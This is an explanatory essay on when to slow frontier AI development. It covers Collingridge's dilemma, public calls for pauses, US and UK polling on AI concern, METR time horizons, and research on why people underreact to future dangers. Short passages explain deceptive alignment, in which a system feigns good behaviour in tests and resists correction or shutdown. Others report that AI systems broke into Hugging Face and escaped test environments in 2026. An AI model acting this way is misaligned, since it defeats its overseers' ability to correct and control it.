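# Public attention to AI risk and when to slow AI development

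## The timing problem and the terms needed to state it

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and some politicians have asked the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems to pause or slow down. They usually argue that future systems could do harm on a very large scale, possibly including human extinction, and that safety work needs time to catch up. People who accept this argument still disagree about when to act on it. Early on, a slowdown does little economic damage because little of the economy depends on AI, but the danger is still a forecast and few people see the need. Later, everyone may see the need, but by then the companies are richer, more people rely on their products, rival countries are also competing to develop AI, and it may be too late to prevent the worst of the harm.

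### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the timing problem for technology in general in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful social effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

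Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells one of Collingridge's examples, the car. In 1908, changing how people designed and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time Collingridge was writing, the bad effects were well known, but changing course had become very hard. Mature technologies depend on one another, so altering one means altering many. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, change also becomes politically harder because the technology gains firms and users with a stake in it, who resist controls.

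Collingridge responded to this problem by giving up on forecasting and recommending decisions that are easy to correct. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the damage is small and they can undo it quickly at little expense. Croy objected that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can say how much of it to buy without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. In Croy's view, knowledge comes by degrees, and with most technologies people are somewhere between knowing nothing and finding out too late. This fits the argument over AI fairly well. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a 2023 debate on pausing AI, quotes David Manheim, a participant who came away convinced that the vast majority of the disagreement was over predictions and not values.

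Society has also controlled technological risks better than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that advocates of control often failed at first but succeeded later. Regulators made cars cleaner only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Civil aviation and nuclear power became safe in a different way, because engineers built in several layers of backup and a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the equipment. But according to the article, catching up late counts as success only if whatever bears the damage in the meantime does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly.

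Some of the harms that people fear from AI would fail that condition. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, people might discover the mistake within a day and still be unable to undo it. Late control would then be impossible, not just "costly and slow", as Collingridge put it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes the related point that intervening on limited information may prevent harms that spread in cascades, while waiting for full information may make intervention too late. The ordinary argument for waiting is that people can learn from mistakes and repair them, and it fails when the harm is irreversible. Even so, the earliest possible moment to halt may not be the best one, since an early halt has drawbacks of its own and might use up time that would be worth more later.

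### Frontier AI and the fear of losing control

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. In March 2023, those systems included GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Lawmakers need a measurable threshold, and often use the amount of computation that goes into training a system. A US bill of September 2026 sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and would have an official adjust the number every year, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports.

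Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train a system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, says that not even the creators of such systems can "understand, predict, or reliably control" them.

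People fear losing control of AI because training might produce a system whose goals differ from the intended ones. Whatever its goals are, the system will usually achieve more of them if nobody corrects it or switches it off, so a system more capable than its overseers might prevent them from doing either. It might also behave well during tests only because good behaviour gets it released, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

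Each step is open to dispute. In the 2023 debate, the researcher Nora Belrose argued that developers had already taught language models to behave fairly well, and took this as a sign that alignment was going well. Critics answered that a deceptive system would look the same from outside, so the good behaviour was weak evidence either way. Estimates of the danger are personal judgements. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Much smaller losses of control have already happened. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's own systems broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test.

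Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems. Campaigners often call this recursive self-improvement. If each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, the time between the first clear sign of danger and the danger itself could become shorter than the time a legislature needs to pass a law. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, singled out recursive self-improvement when he called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

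### Concern, salience and political will

People discussing public opinion on AI often conflate concern, salience and political will. Concern is the share of people who tell pollsters that a risk worries them. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the issues people say matter most to them or decide their vote. Political will is the willingness of those in power to accept a measure's downsides.

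The US midterm elections of November 2026 show how much concern and salience can differ. On concern, the podcast host Rob Wiblin cites a finding that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. On salience, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* places AI outside the top three issues and perhaps fourth or fifth among the causes of the swing against the governing party. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll that suggests higher salience, with more than half of voters saying that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The two estimates are hard to compare because a voter can call an issue weighty without ranking it first, and because the poll combined AI with data centers, which people may oppose for local reasons.

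Binding rules on AI also require political will. President Trump opposes such rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives, which Wiblin thinks will be hard to find at today's level of concern. In Britain, more than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament asked the prime minister in September 2026 to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

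### Pauses, slowdowns and bans

A pause halts the training or development of AI systems beyond some level until a set date or event. For example, the September 2026 US bill sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would stop work on advanced systems until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. A slowdown is a lasting reduction in the rate of AI progress, without a halt. *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a Team Human campaign led by popular online video makers, petitions for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

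In a conditional pause, a company or government commits in advance to stop if a stated capability or danger sign appears. In a unilateral pause, a single company or country stops while its rivals continue. This needs nobody else's agreement, but the leader's advantage limits how long it can last. A developer two years ahead can stop for a little under two years without losing first place. The categories overlap. If one company promises to stop once its models pass some test of dangerous ability, the promise is both conditional and unilateral.

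Unlike all of these, a ban forbids a kind of system outright, need not have an end date, and may allow work on less capable systems. The Sanders and Casar bill contains both a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### The public calls of 2023 and 2025

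The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023 called on every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the companies would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check compliance. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research could continue, as could the use of products already on the market. The signatories also wanted the pause to be verifiable, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that they had not explained how anyone would verify it.

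More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no company paused. Aguirre (2024) conceded a year later in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Governments did more. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute credited it with starting the global conversation about AI risk, but the European law was already in draft when the letter appeared.

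Even among people who feared AI, few defended a simple six-month pause. Astral Codex Ten reports that the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find one participant to argue for it, although many had signed the letter. Most expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, in which case the pause would have stopped nothing.

The second call, on 30 May 2023, proposed no policy. Its single sentence said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers explained that experts found it hard to voice their worries about the most severe risks, and that a short statement was meant to overcome this. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023),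 the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their names mattered more than the text, because they made it hard for politicians to dismiss the fear as a fringe belief. The statement did not require the three companies to stop building stronger systems, and they continued.

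On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a third call, for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense". The first signatories included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. The number of signatories later passed 134,000.

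The institute released a US poll on the same day. In it, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, inferred from the second figure that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not support that inference, because people who did not endorse the status quo may have been undecided.

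Critics such as the policy writer Dean Ball complained that the statement didn't explain how a ban would work. Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, was among those who replied that a public consensus moves people to work out the details, as a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety recounts. Within a year, legislators had tried to work them out. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Sanders and Casar introduced theirs in the US. By early November the American bills had not got past committee, and the British one had no government backing. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) connects Sobel's bill with that summer's incidents, in which AI systems got out of their test environments, so the 2025 statement can be only part of the reason for it.

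### Four positions on timing

Some people would save a pause for later, when AI is more dangerous than it is now. Others would slow AI development as soon as possible. A third group would prepare the means to slow development now and use them when a set condition is met. AI company employees asked for this kind of preparation in an open letter of July 2026. The last group would not slow AI at all, because they expect a slowdown to do more harm than good.

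## Public concern about AI from 2021 to mid-2026, set against what AI could do

Much of the disagreement about when to slow AI development rests on a guess about public opinion. If people worry more as AI becomes more capable, support for slowing down will grow along with the danger, and waiting does less harm than it seems to. Otherwise, campaigners could wait a long time for support that never comes. US polls now cover enough years for a rough test of this guess. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare, because most surveys give a single snapshot.

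### METR's time horizon

A test also needs a measure of what AI could do in the same years. The best-known one comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long each task takes them. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each. They succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which a system would succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this figure, called the 50% time horizon.

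A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which the system usually finishes several times faster. The system has about an even chance of success across such tasks overall, but its chance varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours on the tests then in use. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

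Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached about four minutes in March 2023. In revised estimates, METR (2026) put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at an hour and Claude Opus 4.5, from the end of that year, at five hours and 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon grew about 180-fold, or seven and a half doublings, in the just under three years between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

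METR's figures have large margins of error. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from five to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR accepts that its tasks are much tidier than ordinary paid work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark.

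For a comparison with polls, though, the rate of growth matters more than the exact level, and it is also less uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. Even at the bottom of its range, Opus 4.6's horizon was more than 70 times GPT-4's.

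By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used harder tasks and found time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months.

### One jump, then a plateau

The longest American series on general concern comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks adults how they feel about the spread of AI into everyday life. They can answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest wave, which covered 3,488 people between 22 and 28 June 2026. The "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT spread, and has stayed within two points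 of that since.

Since 2023, the polling company YouGov has asked the narrower question of how concerned people are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 US adults were very or somewhat concerned. In November, YouGov got 43% from 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs reported that the figure had dropped to 36% among 1,110 adults surveyed between 27 November and 3 December 2024. According to YouGov (2025), it was 37% in March 2025 and 43% among 1,112 adult citizens at the end of June.

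The fall from 46% to 36% is too large to be chance, but the rise in 2025 is less certain. A poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of around four points, so a six-point change between two such polls is only just larger than sampling noise would produce. The closest measure for early 2026 is YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), which ran from 18 February to 1 March. In that survey, 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, but the question did not name AI.

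Gallup, which polls Americans each year with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share choosing harm goes from 40% in 2023 down to 31% in 2025 and back up to 39% in 2026. Side by side with METR's measure, the three American series run as follows:

| Year | METR's 50% time horizon for leading models | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: concerned that AI could end the human race | Gallup: AI does more harm than good |
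|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 30 seconds (GPT-3.5) | 38% | – | – |
| 2023 | 4 minutes (GPT-4) | 52% | 46% in April, 43% in November | 40% |
| 2024 | 40 minutes (OpenAI's o1, in December) | 51% | 36% in November and December | – |
| 2025 | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 50% | 37% in March, 43% in June | 31% |
| 2026 | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 52% | – | 39% |

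Concern jumped in Britain too. Since 2016 YouGov has asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that 5% picked robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in mid-2023. No other cause on the list gained over those last 15 months. The share who wanted the government to draw up contingency plans for AI rose by 20 points in a year, to 64%. These figures stop in 2023, so they confirm the jump but don't cover the plateau.

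### Whether concern lags behind capability

Concern did not keep pace with capability after 2023. Pew's figure was the same in June 2026 as three years earlier, and Gallup's was one point lower. But "lag" is not quite the right word, because it suggests that the public was slow to see the danger and is now catching up. Nearly half of Americans said they were concerned about extinction when the best available system could handle tasks of about four minutes. If anything, people worried about extinction early, and that worry then declined while the systems improved fastest.

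Unlike a time horizon, a percentage also cannot keep doubling. It counts each concerned person once, however concerned they are, so a flat line could hide growing alarm. The YouGov polls allow a partial check because they separate the "very" from the "somewhat" concerned. The "very concerned" group went from 19% in April 2023 to 18% that November and 16% in June 2025, so on this question at least, there is no sign that alarm grew.

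Many people noticed that AI was improving. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University's telephone poll of 1,397 American adults from 19 to 23 March, found that 51% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected and only 8% thought it was developing more slowly. Gallup also found that somewhat fewer people than in 2023 said AI was worse than a human at driving or at giving medical or financial advice. So ignorance of the progress can't fully explain the plateau.

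The last year of data looks less flat. In trend figures from Quinnipiac University (2026), the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, compared with a two-point change in Pew's figures over roughly the same time. Part of the difference comes from the answer choices. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% do, whereas Quinnipiac offers only good or harm. Over that year, the share giving Quinnipiac no opinion fell from 18% to 11% and the share expecting more good fell by four points, so much of the rise may have come from people making up their minds.

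In December 2025, the survey firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults whether AI's impact on America's future made them more optimistic or more concerned, without offering "equally" as an option. Verasight's *Americans are more concerned than optimistic about AI's impact* reports 59% concerned and 35% optimistic. The corresponding figures in Pew's 2025 survey, which included a middle option, were 50% and 10%. The two questions differ in other ways, but many people in Pew's middle group seem to lean towards optimism when they have to choose.

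The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Because 1,241 people took part both times, the comparison is less affected by differences between the samples. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who expected AI's impact on the US to be negative over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Over the same period, opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%.

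Annenberg finished interviewing on 19 July 2026, so its figures mostly predate any public reaction to that month's break-in at Hugging Face. CBS News and AP-NORC polled Americans in September, after the break-in.

### What a "concerned" answer means

The April 2023 poll found that 46% of respondents were concerned about AI causing human extinction, a figure that is hard to interpret. Critics suspected that YouGov had led people to the answer, since an earlier question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". In response, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April. The result was again 46%, even though the new poll asked about AI before mentioning a pause, mixed AI in with eight other possible causes of extinction, and put the concern question only to people who had not called extinction by AI impossible.

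So the earlier question had not produced the number, but the answers about other causes give a reason to doubt its size. A quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, and 37% about an asteroid. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Before naming any of them, YouGov had asked about extinction in general, and 43% were concerned, yet 66% were then concerned about extinction by nuclear war. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned about one cause of extinction should be concerned about extinction. Some people seem to say a danger worries them just because the question names it. Survey researchers use the term "acquiescence" for the general tendency to go along with whatever a question proposes.

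The phrase "how concerned are you about the possibility" is also ambiguous. The poll may count together people who answer "very concerned" because they think AI is fairly likely to cause human extinction and people who think this is very unlikely but give the same answer because extinction would be so bad.

Fewer people express concern about AI when they have to choose between dangers. In the April 2023 poll, AI came fifth of nine, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. In Britain that summer, 17% put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, compared with 55% for nuclear war. When YouGov asked Britons what first came to mind about AI, 17% thought of its apocalyptic potential and 52% thought of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society.

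Wording doesn't always matter so much. In April 2023, YouGov tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it included the open letter's warning, and 60% when it included both the warning and the critics' reply. Days earlier, 69% of a different sample had supported a pause when asked a question worded identically to the second version. People seem to have held a fairly settled view that a pause sounded reasonable, though none of the versions described the possible downsides of a pause.

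These problems cast much more doubt on the measured level of concern than on the trend. If some people agree with the extinction question without being really concerned, about as many should do so in each wave, so the fall between 2023 and 2024 would remain, as would Pew's plateau. The 46% works as a baseline, though it doesn't mean that nearly half of Americans were living in fear of AI.

### The harms people name

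Job loss dominates public concern about AI. Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Gallup's survey, 79% expect fewer jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Quinnipiac recorded the steepest rise, from 56% to 70% in under a year. A CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults in mid-May also found that a majority expect AI to take jobs away.

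Far fewer people fear for their own job. Among employed people in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 30% were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% in 2025 and 24% in May 2023. That is still less than half the share who expect jobs in general to disappear. YouGov, by contrast, found that the share of workers who thought AI would cut jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

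Annenberg's respondents were most pessimistic about privacy, which 69% expected AI to harm over the next decade, followed by children's safety online (61%), jobs (58%) and the accuracy of news (51%). But in the spring wave, more respondents expected AI to be good for medical research (57%) than bad for it (16%).

People mention electricity mainly when they talk about data centers. Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed having one in their community. Given three possible reasons, 72% of these opponents chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. In Annenberg's survey of the general public, only 38% expected AI to have a bad effect on household bills, and 26% were unsure. Opposition to data centers may have grown so quickly because they give people with a general complaint about AI something specific that a local council can refuse.

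Concern about loss of control is harder to rank because pollsters often don't ask about it. None of the 13 areas in Annenberg's surveys covers it. Extinction is the closest substitute they ask about, and it ranks low when people can compare it with other harms. In the early 2026 survey about technology in general, YouGov found 84% concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 41% about the end of the human race. In June 2025, 63% of Americans were very concerned about AI-made fake video and audio, and 16% about extinction.

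The public's worries may affect which policies it supports. A law against deepfakes, a ban on chatbots for children or a refusal to build a data center would each address a common worry without slowing frontier AI much, if at all. A pause mainly addresses a danger that fewer people think about.

### Young adults and the parties

The overall share of adults in Pew's surveys who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, but younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. The share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose faster, from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

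Young people were already more worried than older people about AI ending humanity. In April 2023, 60% of under-30s were concerned about it, compared with 30% of people over 65. Their view of AI in ordinary life changed later, and work is the most likely reason. Gallup found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Their trust in companies fell, and 41% now have no trust at all that businesses will use AI responsibly.

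Polls differ on whether young people are now the most pessimistic age group about jobs. They are in Quinnipiac's poll, where 81% of people born between 1997 and 2008 expect fewer job openings. In the CBS News poll they are a little less pessimistic than older people, and in Pew's they are about as pessimistic as everyone else under 65.

In polls, people more familiar with AI have been more concerned that it could cause human extinction. In the April 2023 poll, 63% of those who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, 13 points above the average. But regular users are also more hopeful about AI's ordinary effects. In June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected AI to be good for society, compared with 26% of all Americans. Many heavy users evidently think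 that AI is useful and might also cause human extinction, and some of the people who build it say roughly the same.

Democrats and Republicans have begun to differ in how much they worry about AI. In October 2025, a Clearer Thinking study of 16 worries about AI still found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. By March 2026, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. A September 2026 YouGov summary, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, reports that concern about extinction had risen since 2023 from 42% to 61% among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The increase has therefore come mostly from voters who already oppose President Trump, and his party has the least to gain by responding to it.

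### Concern without salience

Large majorities of Americans favor caution when polled about the speed of AI development. In an Economist/YouGov poll of May 2026, 71% said AI development was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In a Fox News survey of registered voters, eight in ten wanted AI developed carefully, while two in ten preferred to go fast and stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

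They matter less if voters care more about other things. The Argument, an American political magazine, asked the same 3,008 registered voters about both the danger of AI and their priorities between 29 May and 3 June 2026. According to its *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The wording avoids one of the problems with YouGov's question, because it asks whether extinction is likely, not how concerned people are about it. Some respondents may still have agreed without meaning it.

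Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. About 2% of voters thought it likely and did rank AI that high. So among voters who thought extinction likely, only about one in 13 put AI in their top two, barely more than the 6% among voters as a whole. The other four points or so of that 6% must come from people with different worries about AI.

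Asking people for their top two issues is a demanding measure of concern, and November's NBC exit poll, which used a much less demanding one, suggested that AI mattered more to voters. Even so, if belief in extinction affected people as most beliefs about mortal danger do, those who held it should have ranked AI much higher than everyone else did. Lakshya Jain, who runs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives.

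## Why a danger that lies ahead wins little support

Long before AI became a political issue, psychologists and political scientists studied why people do so little about dangers they say they believe in. Most of their evidence comes from floods, hurricanes and climate change. Their explanations involve how individuals think, as well as elections, lobbying and the news. Recent tests have cast doubt on a few of the best-known ones.

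### Psychological distance

According to construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed in the late 1990s, people think more abstractly about things that feel further away. Something can feel far away because it is distant in time or space, because it involves strangers rather than friends, or because it seems unlikely. A year before a friend's wedding, people think about love and celebration, and the day before, they think about what to wear. Likewise, someone who expects dangerous AI in 20 years may think of "AI risk" as a general idea, without picturing who would get hurt or what anyone could do about it.

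Hundreds of published experiments test the theory's predictions, but the largest test of its basic claim found almost no effect. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 11,775 people in 78 laboratories. To test distance in time, the researchers repeated a 1998 experiment by Liberman and Trope. Participants imagined everyday actions in the near or distant future and chose between two descriptions of each, one giving its purpose and the other the steps involved. Locking a door, for example, could be described as securing the house or as putting a key in the lock. Distance in time shifted the answers by 0.92 standard deviations in the original experiment, a large effect, but by only 0.08 in the replication, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Distance in space and likelihood had no detectable effect.

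Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the language used, and that some manipulations of distance were weak or confusing. Their reanalysis and a new experiment did show an effect of distance in time. This dispute may not matter much for politics, since people could think more abstractly about a distant danger and still support the same measures against it.

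*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews the evidence on whether people do less about climate change when it feels distant. According to a summary, *Most people feel 'psychologically close' to climate change, find researchers* (2023), only nine of 26 studies found the expected link between distance and climate action, and in 25 of 30 experimental tests, making climate change feel closer did not demonstrably increase action.

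In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed 2,440 US adults forecasts of human-level AI arriving as early as 2026 or as late as 2060, and gave a control group no forecast, according to ScienceBlog. Shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports no meaningful change in support for retraining workers or for a universal basic income. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that support is low because the danger is distant, since the forecasts also barely changed when people expected the job losses to come. The study therefore may not have tested whether support rises when the danger feels closer.

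A danger can also seem remote because people think it will probably never arrive. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey, found that the public considered transformative developments in AI unlikely. It warns that this view could lead to too little investment in long-term safety.

### Judging risk by remembered examples

In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. It makes people overestimate vivid or recent dangers and underestimate those without examples. No one has an AI catastrophe to remember, and human extinction would leave no one to remember it. But science fiction supplies plenty of imaginary examples, so it isn't obvious whether the heuristic should make people overestimate or underestimate the danger from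 AI.

People who have lived through disasters don't seem to favor prevention more than others do, which suggests that a shortage of memories doesn't explain its weak support. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief afterwards. Neither people's own reports of being affected by a disaster in the past ten years nor records of disasters where they lived predicted how much they gave to preparedness. People who thought a future disaster more likely didn't give significantly more either, but those who came out as more patient on a general survey question did.

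Bechtel and Mannino also ran experiments in which they varied what people learned about a measure. In one, a dam would prevent about $20 million of flood damage, and its price was given as $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Support depended on the price, and it rose when people had better information about what prevention achieves. So people seem to respond more to what a measure costs and does than to their own memories. But even people who never had a flood in their street have seen one on television, so we can't learn much from the study about a danger for which nobody has real examples.

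### The finite pool of worry

Another idea, associated with the psychologist Elke Weber, is that people can only worry so much. When one worry grows, others shrink, so a voter anxious about rent or a war has little worry left for AI. Early support came from the 2008 recession, when concern about climate change fell.

COVID-19 allowed a much harder test. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three didn't change significantly. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% said climate change and 33% said COVID-19.

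Evensen and colleagues also counted words in about 124 million British tweets. The share that mentioned climate fell by more than half, from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020, yet people thought climate change was about as serious as before.

One case can't settle whether a new worry displaces an older one. The months between the surveys also included school climate strikes and the Australian wildfires, which may have offset a fall in climate worry caused by COVID-19. Climate change is also an older and more familiar worry than AI, and perhaps a more stable one. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed and cites research in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

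The British result suggests that the limit may lie in how people rank issues, since a person can call any number of issues serious but can name only two as the top two. This fits The Argument's finding that many voters think extinction from AI is likely but few rank AI among their priorities. To rise in that ranking, AI has to displace an issue such as prices or health care, and making people more worried about AI may not be enough to do that.

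### What voters reward

Politicians respond to votes as well as opinions, and Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured how disaster spending affects votes. For each county in five US presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, they added up federal spending per person over the three years before the election, counting disaster relief and preparedness separately. They then checked whether the president's party did better where spending had risen, after allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

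Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. The party gained roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent on relief. Spending on preparedness produced no measurable gain in votes. The federal government spent accordingly, with about $3.05 billion a year going to relief and $195 million to preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

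Preparedness was a much better bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on it prevented $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total. The second figure includes savings from later cycles, each counted as about a third smaller than the one before to allow for interest and wear on the projects. Both numbers are rough. Given the margin of error in their regression, the one-cycle saving could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The numbers are also averages over projects the government chose to do, so the next dollar would probably save less.

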